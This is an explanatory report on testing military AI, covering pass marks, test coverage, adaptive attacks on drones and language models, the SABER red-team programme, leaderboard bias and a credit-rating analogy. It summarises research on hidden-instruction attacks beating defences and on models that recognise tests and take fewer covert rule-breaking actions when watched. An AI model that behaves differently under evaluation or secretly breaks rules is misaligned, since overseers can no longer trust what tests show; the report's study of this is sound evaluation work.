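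The Ministry of Defence recommends that models provide measures of uncertainty that their users can understand. The American manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, but it doesn't name a calibration measure.

### Setting the pass mark

So does the drone pass? The answer depends on the pass mark for recall and on how the assessor combines the five conditions:

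| Method | Score | Pass mark of 85% | Pass mark of 75% | Pass mark of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles together | 86% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Average of the five conditions | 79.6% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Worst condition counts | 62% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

This table leaves out the attack. If the tuned pattern counted as a sixth condition, the worst score would be 41%, and the drone would fail at all three pass marks under that method.

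Counting all the vehicles together raises the drone's score because two-thirds of them were in clear daylight. That is reasonable if the army expects to do two-thirds of its flying in such weather. But an enemy who learns that the drone does badly in snow can wait for snow, which is a strong reason to judge a weapon by its worst condition. Under that method, though, adding a condition can lower the worst score but not raise it, so an assessor who tests twenty conditions may fail a drone that one who tests fewer would pass. The snow result also rests on only 100 vehicles, so it is less certain than the daylight one.

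Neither JSP 936 nor *Principles into Practice*, guidance written with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, sets a numerical pass mark. JSP 936 requires clear performance targets and a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces an existing method, the ministry suggests that performance "globally at least equivalent" to the old method may be appropriate. "Globally" seems to allow better results in daylight to make up for worse ones in snow. *Principles into Practice* refers teams setting targets to a library of use cases in the unpublished second part of JSP 936.

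Leaving the number open makes some sense, because 62% might be good enough for counting lorries at a depot but would be far too low for choosing targets. However, it also means that two competent assessors can disagree about the same evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) identifies this problem in a safety framework that defines how to assess a case but not when to accept it. Civilian rules have a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a review of 37 British and European documents on assuring AI in public services, found that they call for testing but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

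An assessor's most useful freedom is choosing the pass mark after seeing the scores. JSP 936 says that measures of acceptable performance "should" be stated along with the requirements, which would fix the pass mark early, but the ministry uses "should" to mean good practice rather than an obligation.

### Writing the report

An assessment of the invented drone could truthfully state that "the system achieved 86% recall across a range of conditions, including snow." A busy official could read that and approve the purchase without learning that the drone misses more than a third of vehicles in snow, because the 62% recall figure for snow would be in an annex.

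Both governments have rules that help here. The Ministry of Defence requires every model for real-world use to come with information such as its known errors and weaknesses. The US Department of Defense requires testers to document unexpected outcomes, and test strategies must include model cards, short documents that give a model's limits and its results under various conditions. A model card can include the snow figure if the assessor chooses to report it.

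Stricter rules can't remove the need for judgement. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which proposes and tests an assurance framework, found that applying it took substantial flexibility from one use case to the next, and treats that flexibility as a skill assessors need. A buyer can reasonably demand that the report disclose which conditions and images the assessor left out, how strong each degradation was, which attacks were tried and when the pass mark was set. These details make a report much harder to slant.

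### How the AI Model Arena does it

The AI Model Arena is a working example of this procedure. Fawcett says vendors submit their models through a common interface and every model takes the same tests. Advai tests reliability under normal conditions, robustness under edge conditions and security under adversarial ones, which match the daylight, degraded and attacked images above. Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement* lists performance as a fourth category. Neither list mentions calibration, though one of the broader categories could include it.

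Using identical tests prevents the assessor from giving a preferred supplier easier images, but it doesn't correct for test design choices that affect all suppliers. For example, if the test contains little snow, every model that struggles in snow will score too high, and the ministry may not notice. The results go on a live leaderboard, which ranks the models without showing whether any of them is good enough.

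The drone-swarm competition that opened in September 2026 resembles the invented case. The UK Ministry of Defence calls its approach "demonstration by doing" and planned to judge suppliers on how their models perform, rather than on written proposals alone. The public notice gives no measures or pass mark. It refers suppliers to an online session on 9 September for the Stage 1 dataset and evaluation approach. Stage 2, due to finish on 30 October, was to use "increasingly representative data", so the Stage 1 images were presumably less representative. The leaderboard is part of a secure dashboard, which suggests the scores are meant for the ministry and its suppliers rather than the public.

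The Arena also gives suppliers feedback so that they can improve their models, according to Government Technology's *Defence AI Centre launches AI Model Arena*. This helps the ministry get better models, but it can make the test scores unreliable. A supplier that resubmits after each round of feedback will gradually fit its model to the hidden images without ever seeing them. Fawcett similarly complains that developers can train models to do well on ordinary benchmarks, where the tests are known. Using new images in each round would largely solve the problem, but neither Advai's description nor the competition notice specifies whether the Arena does this.

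### Language models and agents

Much of this procedure depends on each image having a right answer. But when a language model summarises intelligence reports, two good summaries may share hardly a sentence. The assessor therefore writes questions, decides what an acceptable answer must contain, and has people or another model mark the results. The assessor might degrade the input by removing pages or rewording the question, or attack the model by hiding an instruction in a document it has to read. The marking scheme gives the assessor the most freedom in these tests, because a generous marker can give credit for a fluent answer that omits a fact the commander needed. The Ministry of Defence warns in JSP 936 that credible but incorrect outputs may mislead operators into poor decisions.

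Agents are even harder to assess. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that repeating a test gives much the same result. This holds less well for agents because their early steps shape their later ones. Two headquarters staffs could give the same planning system the same problem and get different plans without either having made a mistake. The assessor therefore has to run the test many times and judge all the steps the agent took as well as its final answer.

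Repeated runs give the assessor another way to be lenient, through the choice of how many successes count as a pass. An agent that completes a task in 60% of independent runs will pass about 99% of the time if it needs one success in five attempts, but about 8% of the time if it needs all five. The assessor could truthfully write that the agent "completed the task in testing" after a pass under either rule.

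Systems that retain memory are difficult to assess for a different reason. Richard and colleagues describe a system that keeps the battlefield picture up to date as one officer relieves another, and passes on its own inferences mixed with real observations. Its behaviour can change as this material accumulates, but the software version stays the same, so nothing triggers a new test. They recommend approving such systems for narrower purposes, monitoring them in service and setting conditions under which the test evidence expires.

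The American manual on testing AI, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI until testing methods for it mature. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for it. If the agents run on language models, as seems likely, the department's manual does not cover the testing it has promised.

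## What test coverage can and cannot show

Even an assessor who takes the demanding option at every step must eventually stop testing, and someone then has to decide how much the results prove. The easiest result to interpret is that the system never failed, which is also the result every vendor wants.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the drone flies n trials, each of which ends in success or failure, and it succeeds in all of them. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want enough trials to push that chance down to 5%, which gives

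n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence is roughly three divided by that rate, so ruling out a rate ten times smaller takes about ten times as many trials.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a drone with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 299 trials without failing at most one time in twenty. The chance that this particular drone has a failure rate below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable such drones usually are.

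Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim from 299 to 473, so an assessor who sees a failure in trial 250 has a strong reason to blame it on a flat battery and exclude it. Fixing the fault and continuing from trial 251 is no better, because the repaired drone is a different system and its count should restart from zero. Repeating the whole test also weakens the evidence if the vendor submits only the best result. A drone that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing one 299-trial test, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

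The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A drone that films ten trucks on each of 30 flights has 300 chances to fail, but all ten trucks on a flight share the same light, weather and camera settings. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

Effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

N is the total number of trials, m is the number on each flight, and r is the correlation between results on the same flight. If r is 0.5, the 300 trucks provide about as much evidence as 55 independent trials. If the test produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then a little over 5%, not the 1% the report might have claimed. Failures in combat are correlated too. If a hundred drones carry the same model, a pattern that hides a truck from one will probably hide it from all of them.

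The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and military systems differ most from civilian ones in this respect. Suppose the drone misses one in five trucks under netting and never misses any other truck. If 2% of the trucks in the test are under netting, the drone's failure rate is 0.4%, and it has about a 30% chance of a clean run over 299 trials. After a clean run, the assessor would correctly certify a failure rate below 1% for the test conditions, but the rate would rise to 20% if the enemy put netting over every truck.

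Ruling out a 1% failure rate separately in five conditions takes 1,495 trials without a failure, and the army needs another 1,495 after the vendor retrains the model. That many trials are feasible with stored images but not with most live flying, so assessors look for ways to learn more from fewer tests.

### Covering combinations of conditions

An assessor can reduce the number of tests needed by choosing them carefully. Suppose the drone's operating conditions involve ten factors, such as light, height and ground cover, each with four possible values. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which is too many to fly. But if most faults need only two conditions to coincide, the assessor can aim to cover every pair of values instead. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover.

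Every flight sets all ten factors at once, so it covers 45 pairs of values. Sixteen flights could cover all 720 pairs if they never repeated one. Some repetition is unavoidable, but thirty flights would cover every pair while trying about 0.003% of the full combinations.

The same reasoning works for larger groups of conditions:

| Conditions that coincide | Combinations to cover | Covered by one flight | Fewest possible flights |
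|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 |
| All 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a set of tests. An assessor can also calculate it for tests that weren't designed for coverage, a problem that *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* addresses. Five ordinary test flights, for example, can cover at most 225 of the 720 pairs, or 31%. A buyer could ask for the coverage figure and a list of the missing pairs.

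The coverage figure depends on how coverage is counted. Someone has to decide which combinations are valid, and while excluding snow at 40 degrees is sensible, excluding snow at dusk might just be convenient. The assessor also has to divide continuous factors, such as height, into bands. Using two bands per factor instead of four leaves only 180 pairs to cover, so the same flights get a better score. The figure also leaves out any condition that nobody listed, such as netting.

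A pair also counts as covered after a single trial. If the drone fails in one out of ten flights with low sun and wet ground, a single flight in those conditions will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Under the failure-rate formula, ruling out a 10% failure rate for each pair separately takes 29 failure-free trials per pair, so at least 29 × 16 = 464 flights. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes at least 4,784.

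The case for covering pairs comes from ordinary software, where most failures involve only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes. Accidents involving AI can also involve a combination of conditions. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, cite a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Both are common, and a test set could include many of each without ever showing them together.

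The evidence from machine learning is encouraging but comes largely from simple images. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) found, using handwritten digits, that combinatorial coverage could identify test sets that stressed a model and training sets that made a model more robust. The method is designed for people who have no rights to the model, as is common for defence assessors. A more elaborate version uses a separate neural network to extract features from the images and counts combinations of those features. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that coverage measured this way correlates strongly with the number of faults found.

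Combinatorial testing can find faults that appear only when objects occur together. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a tool that pastes known objects into one picture, covers every combination of labels, and checks whether the model names all the objects. An army could do this with a truck and an ambulance. The survey also warns that such artificial images may stop making sense, and failing to recognise a tank in an unrealistic place, such as on a church roof, isn't necessarily a fault worth fixing. Combinatorial tests can also catch more mundane bugs. *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (2020) found that testing combinations of settings mattered for exposing bugs in machine learning software.

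None of these results lets an assessor convert a coverage percentage into a failure rate. An assessor who reports that tests covered 95% of pairs gives the buyer useful information about what was tested, but the other 5% could still contain the condition that matters most.

### Counting neurons

Testers of ordinary software often measure the share of the program's code that their tests have run. This measure is nearly worthless for a neural network, which runs much the same code whatever image it receives. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced neuron coverage as an alternative, showed that ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code in every network tested.

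A neuron is a unit in the network that turns its inputs into a number. It counts as covered if at least one test input pushes that number above a chosen threshold.

Neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once / all neurons

The same ten inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any of *DeepXplore*'s networks, so the new measure looked much harder to satisfy. However, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100%. The gap probably comes from different networks and thresholds. An assessor who chose a convenient threshold might therefore be able to report almost complete coverage with 25 photographs.

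In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tested whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults, using four image datasets and five networks. They drew test sets of equal size, measured the coverage of each, and counted the faults each one revealed. Because a hundred blurry photographs may all fail for the same reason, they grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault. With natural images, they found no correlation between coverage and faults. A simple measure of how varied the images were did much better, and it can be calculated without access to the inside of the model.

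Most of the later evidence agrees. The survey counted 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing by May 2025, and those that examined neuron coverage mostly found a weak link with errors or none. According to the survey, the idea looked better at first because researchers often tried it on images they had doctored to cause errors, and doctoring tends to raise coverage too. In experiments by Li and colleagues that the survey summarises, the doctoring explained most of the success.

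There is better evidence for some other internal measures. Surprise coverage compares a network's response to a test image with its responses to the training images, and the survey cites work in which it rose with the number of errors. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) first identified the pathways most involved in failures, then found that inputs covering more of those pathways failed more often. This result is fairly unsurprising, since the pathways were chosen for their connection with failure. The method could help an engineer find the source of a known problem, but it is less useful to an assessor who doesn't yet know what the problem is.

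Kim and colleagues examined a newer coverage measure that replaces the threshold with a measure of how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Adding tests can lower this score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors' solution was to ignore any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In this example, running the +5 and −5 pair first gives a final score of 62.5, while running it last gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on real networks, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. An assessor could therefore raise the coverage figure by reordering the same tests.

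A buyer shouldn't pay much for neuron coverage, and certainly shouldn't accept it as a pass mark, because it reliably shows only that the network's neurons were active during the test. Measuring it also requires access that vendors dislike giving.

### Opponents who adapt

Testers who measure coverage treat the world as a list of conditions to work through, but an enemy can study the drone, see what works and try again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defence works. A fixed attack is one that the tester prepared earlier, such as the old printed pattern in the drone assessment.

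In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences meant to stop people from extracting harmful information from language models or controlling them through hidden instructions. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

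A report needs to say more than that somebody tried an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive tests. Those inventors stopped too early even though they were mostly risking minor embarrassment, and an assessor whose next contract depends on the client has more reason to do the same.

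Language-model agents show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set up 21 scenarios in which one language model attacked another. On the first attempt, the attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time. When the attackers had 15 rounds to see the defender's answers and change approach, they succeeded 8.3–19.0% of the time. A test that stopped after one round would have made all the defenders look nearly invulnerable. Three attackers together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

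The closest civilian equivalent to the drone is a camera system that detects people. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against printed patterns, using 94 kinds of pattern and 94,000 images. They scored detection with average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence settings into a number from 0 to 100. Under attack, the detectors averaged about 31 without a defence, about 77 with the best defence, NutNet, and 76 with another called PAD. With DIFFender, the weakest of the nine defences in that comparison, they averaged 56.

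Adaptive attacks then got past several of the defences, and they did more damage to NutNet than to DIFFender. PAD resisted them well, but it takes about 30 seconds to process each image, which is too slow for a drone flying past a truck. It also did worse than many of its rivals when Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patterns and photographed them, because it tended to mistake people for patterns. The best defence on fixed images was therefore not the best against adaptive attacks, and a single robustness score would have hidden both this and PAD's weaknesses.

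Fixed attacks still have some use. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about protecting Google's model from hidden instructions, describes them as valuable for a baseline measure of vulnerability. They are easy to run and repeat, and if a system fails them, testers don't need a more sophisticated attack to show that it is vulnerable. But passing them is little evidence that the system would withstand an enemy who has captured one of the drones and has a month to study it.

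A vendor could fairly object that laboratory attackers have advantages a real enemy would lack. They often know exactly how the defence works and get unlimited attempts, while an enemy has to place a pattern on a muddy truck without knowing which model the aircraft overhead is using. Laboratory tests cannot settle this objection.

### SABER and AI in the field

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, is trying to settle the question with a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The Pentagon is already buying battlefield AI, but DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* page that researchers usually test attacks under "relatively pristine control" and that the technology's security risks on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

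SABER will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme of repeated exercises against autonomous ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years. Contractors develop the attacks and combine them into a toolkit for a government team to use. The attacks can include printed patterns, corrupted training data, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as they affect the AI.

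The design addresses several complaints about laboratory tests. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each exercise will last at least seven days, and the red team will get different amounts of information about its target, from full access to almost none. Comparing results across these levels of access should show how much an enemy gains from capturing a drone. DARPA will also record how much computing power the attackers need, and will judge them partly by whether they degrade the human supervisor's decisions. A pattern that fools the model without affecting those decisions should therefore count for less.

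SABER excludes language models, so it won't help with the planning agents the department is now introducing. It covers assessing weaknesses but not repairing them, although the red team will share feedback with the people running the vehicles. Participants in the exercises need a secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so a ministry in another country or a company selling to the Pentagon may never see the results.

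In February 2026, DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract under the programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports, despite its headline, that BAE will develop techniques for assessing the vehicles. DARPA doesn't run the programme offices that want the vehicles, so the work is funded centrally by a buyer with little reason to want them to pass. However, BAE is a large arms manufacturer and would have a conflict of interest if the red team's target were one of its own products.

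### New places and seasons

A drone can also fail when it is moved to a new location, even without enemy interference. *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping* (2020) trained models to classify land use from satellite images of particular continents or seasons, then tested them on others. Performance on the unfamiliar continents and seasons varied widely. Models have improved a great deal since 2020 and may generalize better now, but a buyer would want to see that tested on the model it is buying.

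A proper test of whether a model works in new places requires keeping some places out of its training data entirely. IQT, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, ran such a test on a model that finds aircraft in overhead images. IQT's *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2* describes 164 sets of test images from 75 locations. The training data included images of 30 of these locations, taken on different days, but none of the other 45. Comparing the model's scores on the two groups shows how much its performance depends on having trained on images of the same location.

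A model's overall score can fall sharply when the mix of conditions changes, even if the model performs exactly as tested in each condition. Suppose the invented drone, with its 90% recall in clear daylight and 62% on snow, spends the winter somewhere with 70% of the vehicles on snow and the rest in clear daylight. Its overall recall falls from 86% to about 70%. An army can work this out before sending the drone only if it has the separate scores as well as the overall one.

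Combinatorial coverage can give some warning here. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two datasets by the combinations that appear in one but not the other, to predict how a model trained on the first will perform on the second. This also answers an old criticism of combinatorial coverage, that most possible combinations never occur in nature, because the assessor only has to look at those that occur in the new place. If the army's photographs of a northern border often show low sun on snow, and the training data never does, the army knows to test the drone in those conditions next. It still needs the test, because a model may cope well with a combination it has never seen.

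### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty is that language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to judge which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. The models were better at telling the two apart in records of agents at work than in ordinary chats, which is a problem for military buyers, who increasingly want agents.

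Whether a model can tell it is being tested matters because models don't always behave the same way when they know. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. The experiments used contrived situations, so the size of the effect in a military headquarters is unknown.

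The failure-rate formula fails here, much as it did with the netting, because the trials no longer represent real use. The test itself can affect the result, so running 3,000 trials instead of 300 wouldn't help if the model recognised all of them. Military exercises may be especially easy to recognise because they use invented countries and tidy unit names. An assessor can reduce the problem by replaying real operational data, and can compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its records from service. This concern applies mainly to language models and the agents built on them, since a camera model that looks for trucks has no comparable representation of a test.

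### Picking the winner of a leaderboard

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Model Arena can compare up to 100 suppliers. Choosing the best of many scores introduces an error that doesn't arise when one assessor tests one system. Even if nobody cheats, the highest score tends to overstate how well that system performs, because it is probably due partly to chance.

Imagine 100 models that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Each one answers 1,000 test items, and their errors are independent. Luck will spread their scores around 80%, with a standard deviation of

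√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.26 percentage points

The highest of 100 scores from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 80 + 2.5 × 1.26, or roughly 83%. The ministry would see a clear leader and the supplier would advertise 83%, but the model's expected score on new items would still be 80%.

A pass mark makes this worse. If the ministry requires a score of 82%, each model has only about a 6% chance of reaching it by luck, but with 100 models in the competition, at least one almost certainly will.

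The calculation overstates the problem for a real leaderboard, because all the models take the same test and tend to find the same items hard. If every model misses the truck in deep shadow, that item doesn't affect their ranking. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from luck halves, and the winner scores about 81.6%. More test items also reduce the gain from luck. With 10,000 independent items instead of 1,000, the winner would score about 81%.

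Fresh data removes the effect, on average. The ministry can use the first test to choose a model, then measure that model on images that played no part in the choice. The later stages of the drone-swarm competition could do this if they use new images and the ministry reports the new score separately, because averaging it with the Stage 1 score would bring back some of the luck.

### What an incomplete test is still good for

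Defenders of testing reasonably reply that nobody expects a test to prove that a weapon is safe everywhere. A ministry needs to choose between suppliers and to find faults before soldiers do, and an incomplete test can help with both.

On a large test, chance mainly affects the ranking of models that are close in accuracy. If one model has a true accuracy of 85% and another 80%, the better one will score higher more than 99% of the time on a test of 1,000 items with independent errors. Even against 99 models at 80%, it should score highest about 93% of the time. If the true accuracies are 81% and 80%, the better model scores higher only about 71% of the time, but the ministry then loses little by choosing the wrong one.

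Luck doesn't explain a change in the ranking when the conditions change. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, rates the researchers treat as equivalent. But in one scenario, the rates were 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. The number of published transcripts suggests 15 runs for each model in each scenario, so that is probably nine successes against one, a gap that chance doesn't easily explain. Across all 21 scenarios, agreement between the rankings was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a ministry that only wants a ranking therefore needs a test that resembles the job, because choosing from the overall table could leave it with the weaker model for its purpose.

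Incomplete tests are best at finding faults. The 29 trials that rule out a 10% failure rate also have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that occurs 10% of the time, so even a small test should catch a frequent fault. A clean run always leaves some doubt, but one verified failure proves that a fault exists, whatever the coverage. An assessor looking for faults doesn't need a representative sample and can go straight to the cases with netting and snow. The buyer can't tell from the number of faults found how many remain, although planting known faults in the system gives a way to estimate that.

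A good report can therefore support a narrow but useful claim. For the invented drone, it might state that this version of the model probably finds between 88% and 92% of vehicles in clear daylight and between 52% and 71% on snow, in images from places and flights that were absent from the training data. Those ranges treat the vehicles as independent trials. The report should also give the result of the attack tuned to the model, record how long the attackers spent trying, and list the combinations of conditions that nobody tested. An army could use such a report to plan, for example by not flying the drone over snow, but the report would not justify calling the drone "robust" without specifying what it is robust to.

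## What happened when issuers paid for credit ratings

A narrow, honest report is harder to sell than a clean pass, so it matters who pays for it. The usual cautionary example is credit rating agencies, which judge whether borrowers will repay their debts and are paid by those borrowers. In 2007 and 2008, huge numbers of mortgage products began to lose the agencies' highest rating. Economists have found it hard to prove how much of the damage was caused by borrowers paying for their own ratings, although that is the popular explanation.

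### How borrowers came to pay

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to pay what it owes, and how much lenders would then recover. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, to D, for a borrower already in default. Bonds rated BBB or better are investment grade, and traders call the rest junk. The issuer is the company, government or bank that sells the bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch dominate the ratings business.

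John Moody sold the first ratings to investors in 1909, in a printed book that no regulation required anyone to use. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that these ratings changed bond yields, the returns that investors demand, so they gave investors new information.

Regulators later gave investors another reason to care about ratings. In 1936 the US Comptroller of the Currency barred banks from buying "speculative" bonds, as defined in the rating agencies' manuals, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Insurance and pension regulators made similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created an official category of recognised agencies. *Markets* (White, 2010) describes this as regulators outsourcing their judgements about safety. A bond downgraded from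 BBB to BB lost many potential buyers, even if they all thought the agency was wrong.

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings that only one of them had paid for. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) adds three others. Issuers increasingly needed a rating to sell bonds to regulated institutions, the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway made them more eager to prove they were sound, and banks had begun turning pools of loans into securities. Photocopying explains why the agencies wanted a new source of income, but regulation better explains why issuers agreed to pay. The SEC's 1975 category of recognised rating agencies came too late to have caused the change, though the older banking rules could have contributed.

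Issuers pay small fees relative to the sums they borrow. Becker and Milbourn (2011) report in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that in 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of most issues, with a minimum of $67,500 and possible discounts for regular customers. On a $500 million bond, that is at most $212,500. Few agencies still charge investors instead. Hamilton (2011) describes an SEC report in which seven of the ten registered agencies relied mainly on fees from issuers, and two of the other three were shifting to that model.

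Having issuers pay for ratings caused little trouble for about thirty years. Lawrence White gives two reasons in slides for Competition Policy International: the agencies cared about their long-run reputations, and they had thousands of issuers as customers, so no single issuer could do them much harm by threatening to leave.

That protection was weaker for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and sell claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The safest tranche is paid first and is usually rated AAA. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites an SEC sample in which 11 banks arranged 92% of the CDOs built on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. An agency that annoyed one of those banks could lose a noticeable part of its business.

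### When it pays to pass a weak product

An agency gains financially by passing a weak product when

B > q × L

B is the profit the rating agency expects from the extra business, q is the chance that someone traces the bad rating to it, and L is the loss that follows if they do.

Suppose a bank that brings an agency many deals wants a AAA rating for a weak product. Agreeing would earn the agency $3 million in profit from this deal and later ones. If investors found out, they would stop trusting the agency's ratings, and it would lose $100 million in future profit. With a 2% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $2 million, so the agency would profit on average by giving the rating. With a 5% chance, the expected loss rises to $5 million, and the agency would do better to refuse. The break-even chance of discovery is 3%, which is the $3 million gain divided by the $100 million loss.

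The agency can therefore behave well for decades and then stop, without any change in its character. When house prices are rising, a borrower in difficulty can often refinance or sell, so a bad mortgage rating may go unnoticed and q falls. Bad ratings of ordinary bonds can also take a long time to discover, because the bonds may not mature until ten or twenty years after they are first rated. B rises if the agency's business comes from a few large clients. L falls if the agency expects smaller profits in future, or if all the agencies make the same mistake and investors have no better agency to turn to.

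A rating agency can become lenient without anyone there calculating that leniency is profitable. A manager who loses a client over a strict rating hears about it within days, but a bond with a lenient rating may not default until after the manager who approved it has retired. Over time, the agency may promote people who find reasons to approve the ratings clients want.

Bolton and colleagues modelled this trade-off. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency receives private evidence that is right more than half the time. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer then decides whether to pay for it. Issuers don't buy bad ratings, so the agency earns nothing when it proposes one. It inflates the rating if the fee exceeds its expected loss of reputation, and otherwise reports truthfully.

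The model also depends on some investors being trusting, which means they take ratings at face value. These might be fund managers whose pay depends little on how the investment turns out, or whose rules refer only to ratings. The other investors understand the conflict of interest and discount an inflated rating. When more investors are trusting, a good rating is worth more to the issuer, so an agency can charge a larger fee for it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect ratings to be inflated more in a boom, when investors check less and failures are rarer.

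The model assumes that after a default, investors can tell whether the agency lied or was unlucky. Real investors rarely can, because an agency can always blame a recession, so the model probably sets q too high and overstates the effect of reputation.

### Shopping for a pass

Issuers can also get weak products through without any agency cheating. Suppose every assessor is honest but wrongly passes a bad product 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. An issuer who approaches n of them gets at least one pass with probability

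1 − 0.8ⁿ

The chance that at least one of three assessors gives a pass is 1 − 0.512, or about 49%. If only one does and the issuer publishes only that pass, investors see a favourable opinion from an honest firm and don't learn that the other two refused.

The last column below shows how this affects investors if half of all products are bad, good products always pass, and every issuer with a bad product tries the same number of assessors.

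| Assessors tried | Chance that a bad product gets a pass | Share of passed products that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 36% | 26% |
| 3 | 49% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% |

A client gains most from shopping around for a favourable assessment when competent assessors disagree, which is more likely if they work independently. If they all use the same data and method, they will make the same mistakes, and the third opinion will match the first.

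Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model centres on this disagreement between agencies. Each agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and issuers choose which forecasts to publish. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone couldn't explain why ratings became biased only recently. They attribute the change to assets becoming more complex. Agencies largely agree about a simple bond, so its issuer gains little by shopping for a rating. Their forecasts for a complex product are further apart, so the highest one is further from the asset's true value.

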